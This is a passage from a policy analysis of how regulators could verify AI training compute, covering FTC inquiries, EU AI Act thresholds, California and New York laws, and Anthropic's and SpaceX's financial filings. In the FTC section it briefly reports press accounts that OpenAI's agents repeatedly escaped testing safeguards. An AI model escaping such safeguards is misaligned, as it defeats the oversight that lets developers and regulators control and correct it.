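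A provider that is also an investor may therefore hold forecasts, meeting notes and technical papers that explain what its partner wants the machines for. In 2020, for example, Microsoft announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI and designed to train its models. Such documents would help with use verification, although they are better evidence of plans than of completed runs. The provider's evidence is also less independent than an ordinary supplier's, since the provider owns part of the developer and stands to lose if a regulator delays the developer's next model.

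Exclusive contracts could make the records more complete. While OpenAI rented compute only from Microsoft, a regulator could in principle have found all of it in Microsoft's logs. That ended when OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave, two months after the FTC report came out.

### Confidentiality and the partial dissents

The FTC Act allows the commission to publish what it collects if this serves the public interest, but requires it to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In the letter accompanying the orders, the commission's secretary, Tabor (2024), promised the companies ten days' notice before the FTC disclosed anything they had marked confidential. She also promised that the FTC would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously.

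With so few companies, aggregating their figures does little to keep them confidential. If the FTC published the average discount given to OpenAI and Anthropic, each could work out the other's from its own. Staff left out the rates and usually referred to "one CSP" (cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership", so readers often cannot match a finding to a company. A public register of training compute would have the same problem, because only a handful of developers buy compute at the largest scale.

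The commission voted 5–0 to let staff issue the report, but two commissioners who had joined after the orders went out dissented from its section on "areas to watch". In that section, staff suggested that the partnerships might make it harder for other developers to obtain chips, make it costly for a partner to change providers, and give providers sensitive information about their rivals.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called these suggestions speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that the staff had said they had not analyzed the effect on competition. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns and noted that some of the analysis rested on public reporting, but she thought the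 report described the partnerships in more detail than had been available before. Neither objected to the FTC demanding the contracts. Ferguson wanted Congress and the public to understand how the partnerships worked, and thought the narrow scope might have been appropriate in such a fast-moving industry.

### Whether the FTC could ask for usage records

The inquiry shows that a federal agency can gain access to private compute contracts without a new law, a purchase or a foreign customer. But the process was slow. The companies were still supplying information in September 2024, eight months after the orders, and the report appeared four months later.

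The FTC could require such reports regularly, since section 6(b) covers annual as well as special reports. The FTC notes in a footnote that its studies of the tobacco industry have spanned decades. But the agency would need a purpose within its remit, and counting FLOP for safety reasons might not be enough.

A competition inquiry could still produce records that a regulator of training compute would need. FTC staff worried that a provider might favour its partner over other AI developers when chips were short. One provider had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. To check for favouritism, the FTC would want to know how many accelerators each customer requested and received, and when, so it would have a reason to demand allocation logs. It could send the developer a separate order for its job records.

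The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration, which was emphasising AI innovation. But the commission has continued to use its power to order companies to provide information. In September 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, it issued the *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to companies that offer AI companions, asking about advertising, safety and how they handle data.

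### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

The FTC began a consumer protection investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas were civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to obtain documents and testimony for investigations that can lead to enforcement. The FTC can conduct a section 6(b) study without a law enforcement purpose.

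The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, based on Axios reporting, says the FTC's demands are each more than 50 pages long and cover past safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported later that month that officials had confirmed demands for testimony from Anthropic executives.

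None of these accounts mentions cloud contracts, spending or records of compute use, but the FTC may still have requested them. Press summaries of a 50-page demand leave most of it out, and the FTC uses these demands in what the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* describes as "nonpublic investigations".

The FTC's investigators may need some technical records. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that OpenAI's agents had repeatedly escaped testing safeguards in the preceding months. To reconstruct one of those incidents, the FTC would probably want logs showing when the job started, which model it ran and what the agents did. Those logs would be direct evidence of what the compute was used for, but only for the jobs in which incidents occurred.

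## Compute thresholds and reporting duties in the EU and US states

The Federal Trade Commission gets records by sending orders to one company at a time. The European Union and several American states have instead placed standing duties on AI developers, and use training compute to decide which developers must comply. EU law also requires developers to report how much compute they used. The state laws mostly use compute as a threshold, and each developer determines for itself whether it meets it.

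### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *Article 51* presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Assuming, as before, $2 per accelerator-hour, 10^15 FLOP/s and 35% utilisation, a run of that size costs about $16 million. The abandoned federal rules would have set the threshold ten times higher.

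A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties apply to anyone who offers the model in the EU, wherever they trained it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception because it does not pose the risks the law is meant to address, but it must carry out the duties while the Commission decides.

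Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will cross it. They usually learn this before they cross it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's reasoning that training takes planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, they have to keep monitoring their compute use in case the total rises.

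This is much faster than the audits described so far, most of which would begin after a six-week run had ended. It also makes the cloud contract somewhat useful as evidence. If a developer notified the Commission late, the date on its order form would help show when it had planned the run.

In the notification, the developer states the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it estimated the figure. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and impose a fine.

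Developers must also keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This duty applies to models above and below the threshold, though some open-source models below it are exempt. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the computing resources used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

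Energy use could be a useful check on reported compute, because the developer does not write the data centre's electricity bills. If each accelerator and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, 8 million accelerator-hours use about 11 gigawatt-hours. But Annex XI lets a developer that does not know its energy use estimate it from the computing resources used. Such an estimate is derived from the compute figure, so it cannot be used to check that figure.

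### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's total training compute. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding.

Developers must generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate any non-public synthetic training data (text or other material produced by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used for all 100. It may leave out safety tests and experiments that only added to its researchers' knowledge.

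These distinctions can decide whether the law applies. In the $20 million example, only the 6 million hours of the final training run count, not the 2 million hours of experiments, so the total is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the model is below the threshold. If the developer had instead used the 2 million hours to generate synthetic data, all 8 million hours would count, and at the same utilisation the total would be just over 10^25 FLOP. The invoice would be the same in both cases. The cloud provider's logs might not be enough to determine which hours count either, because generating synthetic data can look like serving customers.

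The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train the parent and 5 × 10^24 to train the smaller model, and the smaller model would fall below the threshold. The parent would itself be subject to the rules if the developer put it on the European market, but perhaps not if the developer kept it inside the company.

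Developers can choose how to make the estimate. The hardware-based method is the same as the earlier conversion from accelerator-hours to FLOP. The model-based method uses the design of the model instead. For many large language models it is approximately

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

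The two methods draw on different records, so a regulator can use one to test the other. At 35% utilisation, this model would take about 8.1 million hours on the accelerators in the example. If the cloud bill showed only 3 million hours, the chips would have had to run at about 94% of their peak speed, which is not credible for a large training run. Either the developer had overstated the size of the job or it had also used other chips. If the bill showed 20 million hours, the regulator would want to know what the other 12 million were used for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes this kind of comparison as one way to verify reports, but the guidelines require only one method.

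### The tolerated error

The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, because developers often have to make the estimate before training is complete.

A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Under the assumptions above, runs in that range cost between about $12 million and $23 million. The tolerance matters little for the largest developers, whose models are far above the threshold, but a developer near it has some room to choose whether to report a figure above or below it.

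The guidelines give the example of a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation it would be 30% lower, so this one input can use up the whole tolerance. Developers must record their assumptions, so an official could at least see which utilisation figure they used.

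Under the EU guidelines, every operation counts equally, regardless of numerical precision, whereas the US federal order of 2023 did not specify how to treat operations on less precise numbers. In the EU, a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers on a chip that processes them twice as fast as more precise numbers will reach the threshold in about half as many hours, if utilisation stays the same.

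### Who has to answer the AI Office

The AI Office has been able to request documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

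Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can request information from a model's "provider", which in this law means the developer. The developer must supply its documentation and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The article does not mention the cloud company that rented out the chips, so the AI Office cannot use it to make that company confirm a developer's figure.

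The Office could get some of the same evidence indirectly. It could ask the developer for order forms, invoices and any usage data the developer can download from its cloud account. It could also invite the cloud provider to confirm the hours voluntarily. Both routes could fail if the developer hid a run, because it could also leave out the contract with the provider that hosted the run, and the Office would not know whom to ask.

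The AI Office's powers to inspect a model would not let it calculate the compute used in training. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the office may evaluate a model if a developer's answers are insufficient, and may ask for access to its source code. The law firm CMS noted that the draft detailed rules also allowed access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure. Officials could count the parameters from the weights, but they still would not know how many tokens the developer had trained the model on.

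A 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a stronger power, closer to a contract audit. *Article 75a*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, allows officials to enter business premises in the EU, copy books and records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. The power applies to AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, not to the underlying models. It covers products that a company builds on its own model and those in very large online platforms and search engines, according to *Article 75* in the European Commission's edition.

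ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so officials investigating it could in principle inspect OpenAI's Dublin office, and might find compute records there if these were relevant to the investigation. They could not enter a cloud provider's data centre on the same basis, because the EU AI Act's list of "operators" does not include companies that only rent out machines. They also could not inspect a training cluster in Texas, whoever owned it.

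The AI Office first used its powers to request information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set seems intended to check compute, although the Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions.

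The law could easily go further. Erben and colleagues say one advantage of compute thresholds is that cloud providers could verify a customer's usage without seeing its proprietary information. This works for accelerator-hours, but the legal total is harder to verify this way because it depends on whether the customer was generating training data or answering questions.

### California's vetoed bill

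California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold.

Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check that they complied with the law. They would not have had to report their compute.

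SB 1047 also put duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, which would have included the main cloud providers. The definition used the same speed as the federal proposals, 10^20 operations per second. When a customer wanted enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

- establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for
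- assess whether it intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses from which it connected, with the date and time of each access
- be able to shut down the customer's training or use of models promptly

The operator had to keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. These know-your-customer checks were much like those Egan and Heim had proposed, but they also applied to American customers.

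If a developer claimed that its model was too small for the law to cover, California's attorney general could have used the records to look for a cloud provider that had assessed the same customer and concluded otherwise. The AI Office lacks this check. But the provider's assessment would have been a judgement about the customer's intentions, and the bill did not require a count of the FLOP that the customer eventually used.

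Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. His objection applies to both dollar and FLOP thresholds.

### What $100 million buys

Dividing a dollar threshold by the hourly price gives accelerator-hours, which convert to FLOP as before. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million accelerator-hours. The table shows how much the result depends on the other assumptions, with peak speed fixed at 10^15 FLOP/s.

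| Price per accelerator-hour | Utilisation | FLOP for $100 million | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 15% | 1.4 × 10^25 | $741 million |
| $2.00 | 35% | 6.3 × 10^25 | $159 million |
| $1.50 | 35% | 8.4 × 10^25 | $119 million |
| $0.88 | 35% | 1.4 × 10^26 | $70 million |

The last row represents more than ten times as much training compute as the first. A developer with expensive chips and inefficient software would spend $100 million training a model only slightly above the EU's threshold. With better software, it could train a much larger model for the same money.

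The $0.88 price is $2 after the 56% discount that Google advertised for three-year commitments. To avoid the problem of private discounts, SB 1047 used "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training, regardless of what the developer paid. Free credits would not have reduced the calculated cost to zero, and a developer that owned its chips would have had to calculate a cost as if it had rented them.

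The bill did not specify whether to average the list prices or the prices for long commitments, and it left developers to make a reasonable assessment themselves. In this example, the bill would cover a run of 10^26 FLOP at the list price ($159 million) but not at the discounted price ($70 million).

The rule also weakened the link between the developer's dollar figure and financial records. An auditor can trace the price on an invoice to a payment, but no invoice shows the average market price. To check the developer's figure, the auditor would need the accelerator-hours and a defensible survey of prices. Anyone with the accelerator-hours could estimate the FLOP directly, so the dollar figure would add little evidence.

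In 2024 the dollar condition would rarely have changed the result, because a run of 10^26 operations normally cost more than $100 million. With the chips and utilisation in the example, it would exclude such a run only if the price fell below about $1.26 an hour. Its immediate value was mainly political, because supporters could tell start-ups that nobody who spent less than $100 million training a model from scratch would have to comply.

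The $100 million threshold would have mattered more over time, because as computing becomes cheaper, the same money buys more FLOP and the law would gradually apply only to larger models. This is useful if lawmakers want to regulate whichever few companies are spending the most, but not if they are worried about a particular level of capability. A dangerous model that once cost $150 million to train would fall outside the law when the cost dropped to $80 million, even though it would be just as dangerous.

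### The move to company revenue

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It drops the earlier bill's $100 million condition and duties on cluster operators. The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

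SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The reports do not have to state how much compute was used. The law does not require an audit, and it does not specify how to estimate the number of operations or how much error is allowed. Each developer decides whether it is above the compute threshold, and no outsider routinely sees the calculation.

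New York also replaced a compute-cost test with a revenue test. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of $100 million. It calculated that cost from the final training run at published cloud prices, excluding spending on experiments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and the amended version largely adopts California's definitions, including the revenue test. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. As in California, the Act uses compute to determine which developers it covers but does not require them to report it.

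Revenue is much easier to check than training cost. It is a standard line in a company's accounts, auditors already examine it, and it does not depend on how the company divides its chips between training and inference. It also indicates whether the company can afford to comply. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a large group to put its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary and claim an exemption.

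Revenue is a weak test because a company can train large models while earning little. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. That was enough to pay for many training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but with so little revenue the company would have had only the lighter duties under SB 53. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also have only the lighter duties at first.

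After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which warned against relying on general measures of company size. The group considered compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, preferably combined with other thresholds. SB 53 partly follows this advice, since a developer's revenue matters only if the developer has crossed the FLOP threshold.

FLOP thresholds have the strongest technical justification. A FLOP count does not change with discounts or exchange rates, a developer can estimate it before training, and it is somewhat related to what the model can do. That relationship is weakening. Erben and colleagues point out that newer models gain some of their ability from compute used while answering questions, which a training total leaves out. They would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a threshold that costs $16 million to reach is probably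 too low for that.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists training compute among the criteria. The Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training as indirect measures of compute, so spending records could support a designation even if they were too imprecise to serve as the threshold.

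### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 broadly follows California's approach but adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, reviving an idea from SB 1047. The audit covers developers' compliance with their safety commitments. Compute again determines which developers are covered but is not itself audited.

| Law | Trigger | Does the developer report its compute? | Does anyone audit the figure? |
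|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in the notification and the documentation | Not routinely, but the Commission can ask the developer for evidence |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | No | Not directly; annual audit of compliance |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as SB 53 | No | No |
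| SB 315 | Broadly the same as SB 53 | No | Not directly; annual audit of compliance from 2028 |

An Illinois auditor, like one under the White House accord, might still need a complete list of training runs. Cloud bills would help the auditor check the list, because a large block of accelerator-hours that matched no listed run would need explaining.

The audit also begins only after a developer accepts that the law covers it. If a company wrongly decides that its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, it will not hire an auditor who could correct the mistake. This is a bigger problem for newer companies near the threshold than for companies such as OpenAI and Google, which are too large to plausibly fall below it.

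US state officials may have more direct access to cloud providers than the AI Office does. State attorneys general can generally subpoena records from third parties during an investigation. If California's attorney general suspected that a developer had passed 10^26 operations without complying, he could probably demand the developer's allocation logs and invoices from CoreWeave. He would first need a reason for suspicion, and the developer's public reports do not have to include the operation count that might provide one.

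## What the accounts of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI show about compute

California and New York let AI developers keep their compute totals private, but a developer that sells shares to the public has to disclose a good deal about its spending. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its accounts for the first time in October 2026. SpaceX, one of its suppliers, had disclosed the price of its contract with Anthropic in May. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so outsiders have had to rely largely on leaks.

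### Why investors see these figures

Before a company offers shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus has to include the material facts, roughly those that a reasonable person would consider important in deciding whether to buy. After listing, the company reports every quarter.

An independent auditor must have audited the annual accounts in the prospectus. The auditor usually only reviews figures for part of a year, by questioning managers and looking for unusual changes without testing the underlying records. SEC staff comment on drafts but do not audit the company. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared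 the registration effective on November 18, which allowed the share sale to go ahead but did not certify the figures.

Materiality also affects which compute contracts the public hears about. SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.75 billion a quarter, so investors needed to know about the contract. A company with many large customers may have less reason to name any of them. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer, so CoreWeave can refer to "Customer A".

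### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX filed its prospectus on May 20, 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would pay the full sum of nearly $45 billion only if neither did. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly price.

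SpaceX also named the sites. Its prospectus, quoted in a forum thread by cachecow (2026), *SpaceX S-1*, describes "access to compute capacity across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", two large data centres in the Memphis area.

That sentence doesn't include the number of chips, and a reader can't work it out from the price without knowing the hourly rate. At the illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 856,000 accelerators continuously. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in July 2025 that Colossus 1 had about 230,000. If Anthropic were paying only for those, the price would be about $7.40 per accelerator-hour, which seems far too high for chips of that age. The payment probably also covers many machines at Colossus II.

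The sentence does not give a purpose either. One commenter in the thread concluded that Anthropic was paying "to serve Claude", but nothing in the quoted text supports this over training. The evidence for that use came from an executive at Anthropic, the customer, who said the company intended to use the capacity for inference. That is only a statement of intent, and the same machines could also train a model. At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, a month of the contract would provide almost 8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for nearly eight training runs at California's threshold.

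The figures also went out of date quickly. By October, Anthropic described its commitment to SpaceX as up to $120.5 billion, still ending in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, the monthly payment would be about $3.1 billion.

Before Anthropic published anything, analysts could work out part of its compute supply from other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, July 2026) listed several relevant disclosures. TeraWulf, a data centre company, had reported a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. A financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic had about $35 billion of debt, with the details spread across the filings of four other companies. A CoreWeave contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion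 appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

TeraWulf's power figure is more useful to a regulator than SpaceX's dollar figures. If each accelerator and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 401 megawatts can run about 286,000 accelerators, whatever Anthropic pays for them. But data centre companies don't have to publish power figures for each customer, and analysts could find these contracts only because the suppliers or their lenders were reporting to their own investors.

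### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on October 26 and added third-quarter figures on November 2. The 2025 figures below come from a confidential draft that Reuters saw, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The other figures come from coverage of the public filings.

| | 2025 (full year) | January–June 2026 (interim) | January–September 2026 (interim) |
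|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $18.8 billion |
| All operating expenses | $12.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $34.5 billion |

Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of operating expenses in each period. The net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, much larger than total operating expenses. This loss shows almost nothing about computing, because $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

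Anthropic's compute line measures the capacity it had available, not how much it used. The company says it recognises these expenses "as compute becomes available to us", and that its compute base did not fluctuate with demand during the period.

Changes in the compute line are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. The bill rose 77% to $9.9 billion in the third quarter. But The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

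If the short-term capacity cost 50% more per hour than capacity under a long contract, and Anthropic had bought none of it in the previous quarter, the $5 billion would have bought only as many hours as $3.3 billion under a long contract. Total hours would then have risen by about 47%, while spending rose by 77%.

The mix of chips makes it even harder to convert dollars to FLOP. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which differ in price and peak speed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic did not publish the split between them or its total capacity in gigawatts. A regulator that had only the $8.9 billion figure would have to guess the chips' average price and speed.

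### Commitments to buy more

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it has used so far. Several totals have circulated, and they differ mainly because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases at the end of June 2026, excluding equipment leases |
| $313.8 billion | Purchase commitments in the November amendment's table of obligations |
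| $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of the deals named in the October prospectus, some of them optional or estimated |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease agreements, including some that Anthropic signed after September |

Anthropic's October prospectus left the total for its contractual obligations blank. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table of these obligations had also been blank in the first confidential filing and in five amendments to it. Anthropic filled in the table on November 2, with a total of $895.4 billion. That total excluded another $150–175 billion that the company might pay under agreements with no fixed dollar commitment. By the time Anthropic set its share price, its latest figure was about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic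 Share Price* (2026).

A regulator might learn more from the payments due soon than from the total. Anthropic had $69.8 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). At $2 an hour per accelerator, that would rent about four million accelerators for a year. The true number could be very different, but the estimate gives some advance notice of how much capacity Anthropic expects to have.

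Anthropic must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the machines. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi describes commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that are payable "regardless of actual usage". But Anthropic can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice after early 2027, and the cloud company Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

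Equipment leases make the accounts less comparable over time. Anthropic will pay about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, to lease Google-designed chips from Broadcom. If its accountants treat these as finance leases, part of the cost will appear as interest rather than as an operating expense. Anthropic's reported compute expense could then grow more slowly than its use of computing, because more of the chips are leased.

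### How much went to training

Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from running Claude for paying customers. That is equal to about 27% of its compute bill. The rest covers compute for research, free users and Anthropic's own staff.

Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the bill, went to training, research and internal use. It subtracted the whole cost of revenue from the bill, then up to $640 million for free access to Claude. The calculation is sensible, but Anthropic did not publish a training share.

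The "internal use" could be substantial. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Running Claude to write code is inference, even if the code is for a research project and accountants record the cost as research. An outsider who treated all research compute as training would overestimate training compute.

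At $2 per accelerator-hour, $5.93 billion buys almost 3 billion hours. Under the usual assumptions about speed and utilisation, those hours provide about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 37 training runs at California's threshold, but the published accounts do not show how many runs there were.

### What an auditor tests in a shared cluster

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The same chips can process customers' requests during the day and run experiments at night, so the company has to divide their cost between expense lines. Anthropic has not disclosed how it does this, according to Tom's Hardware.

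Investors care about the split because it affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026. If its accountants had moved another 5% of the compute bill, about $447 million, from cost of revenue to research, the margin would have risen to 88%. Selling Claude would have looked more profitable, with no change in the operating loss.

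An auditor would first ask for the method and check that the company used it consistently from one quarter to the next. For the 10 million accelerator-hours in the earlier example, the auditor would compare the suppliers' invoices with the developer's job scheduler to check that the hours assigned to jobs, plus idle hours, add up to 10 million. The auditor would then check the labels on a sample of jobs. A job labelled "research" should belong to a research team, run research code, and not handle customer requests.

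The auditor can separately check the ledger against sales records. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, so the company has to count the tokens it processes for them. Engineers who know roughly how much compute each model needs per token can estimate how many hours customers should have used. An estimate of 2 million hours would be hard to reconcile with a ledger that assigned only 1 million to serving. The auditor would also want to know who can change the labels, particularly if that person's bonus depends on the gross margin.

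Even if every label is right, the developer must judge how to assign the cost of its 1 million idle hours. If it divides the idle time in proportion to use, serving costs $2.2 million of the $20 million. If it argues that it kept the idle chips ready for a surge in customers, and so assigns all the idle time to serving, serving costs $4 million. As in the defence example, either method might be justifiable.

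When serving and research share a pool of compute, the company also has to decide how to divide the cost of expensive capacity between them. Anthropic bought its $5 billion of short-term compute while customer demand exceeded supply, which could justify charging the extra cost to serving. Charging every workload the average price would also be reasonable if the short-term chips freed other machines for research. The choice could move hundreds of millions of dollars between the expense lines for serving and research, even with no difference in how the chips were used.

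Like a defence contract audit, this work traces costs to particular jobs, but an investor's auditor and a safety regulator would worry most about different errors. A company that wants to look profitable has a reason to classify serving as research, which makes its training compute look larger. A company hiding a training run from a regulator would instead want to classify training as serving. An auditor looking mainly for inflated margins may be slower to question an unusually high cost of serving.

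An auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls could give regulators more confidence in its usage records. Under the usual rules for newly listed companies, Anthropic would receive its first such opinion with its 2027 accounts, in early 2028.

### Why no line names a training run

Companies like Anthropic report expenses by function, such as research or marketing. Accounting rules do not require them to list each research project, and they would rather not tell competitors what each model cost.

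American companies also generally record research costs as expenses as soon as they incur them, so a trained model, unlike a factory, usually does not appear on the balance sheet as an asset whose cost the auditor has to check. If a developer did record a model as an asset, the auditor would need to know which computing hours went into it. International accounting standards require companies to record some development costs as assets, but only once they can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and likely to pay off. A developer can argue that it does not know this until training is nearly over.

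Materiality thresholds make an auditor less likely to pursue a single run. Auditors commonly start from 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which would have been about $23–46 million for Anthropic's 2025 accounts. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $159 million, would have been well above that. But 0.5% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is $166 million, so an auditor who used revenue as the benchmark could now regard the whole run as immaterial.

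### OpenAI's leaked figures

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing would not happen in 2026. Journalists have still obtained some of its figures. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, against revenue of $4.3 billion. Research and development includes salaries as well as compute, so $6.7 billion is an upper limit on research compute in the accounts.

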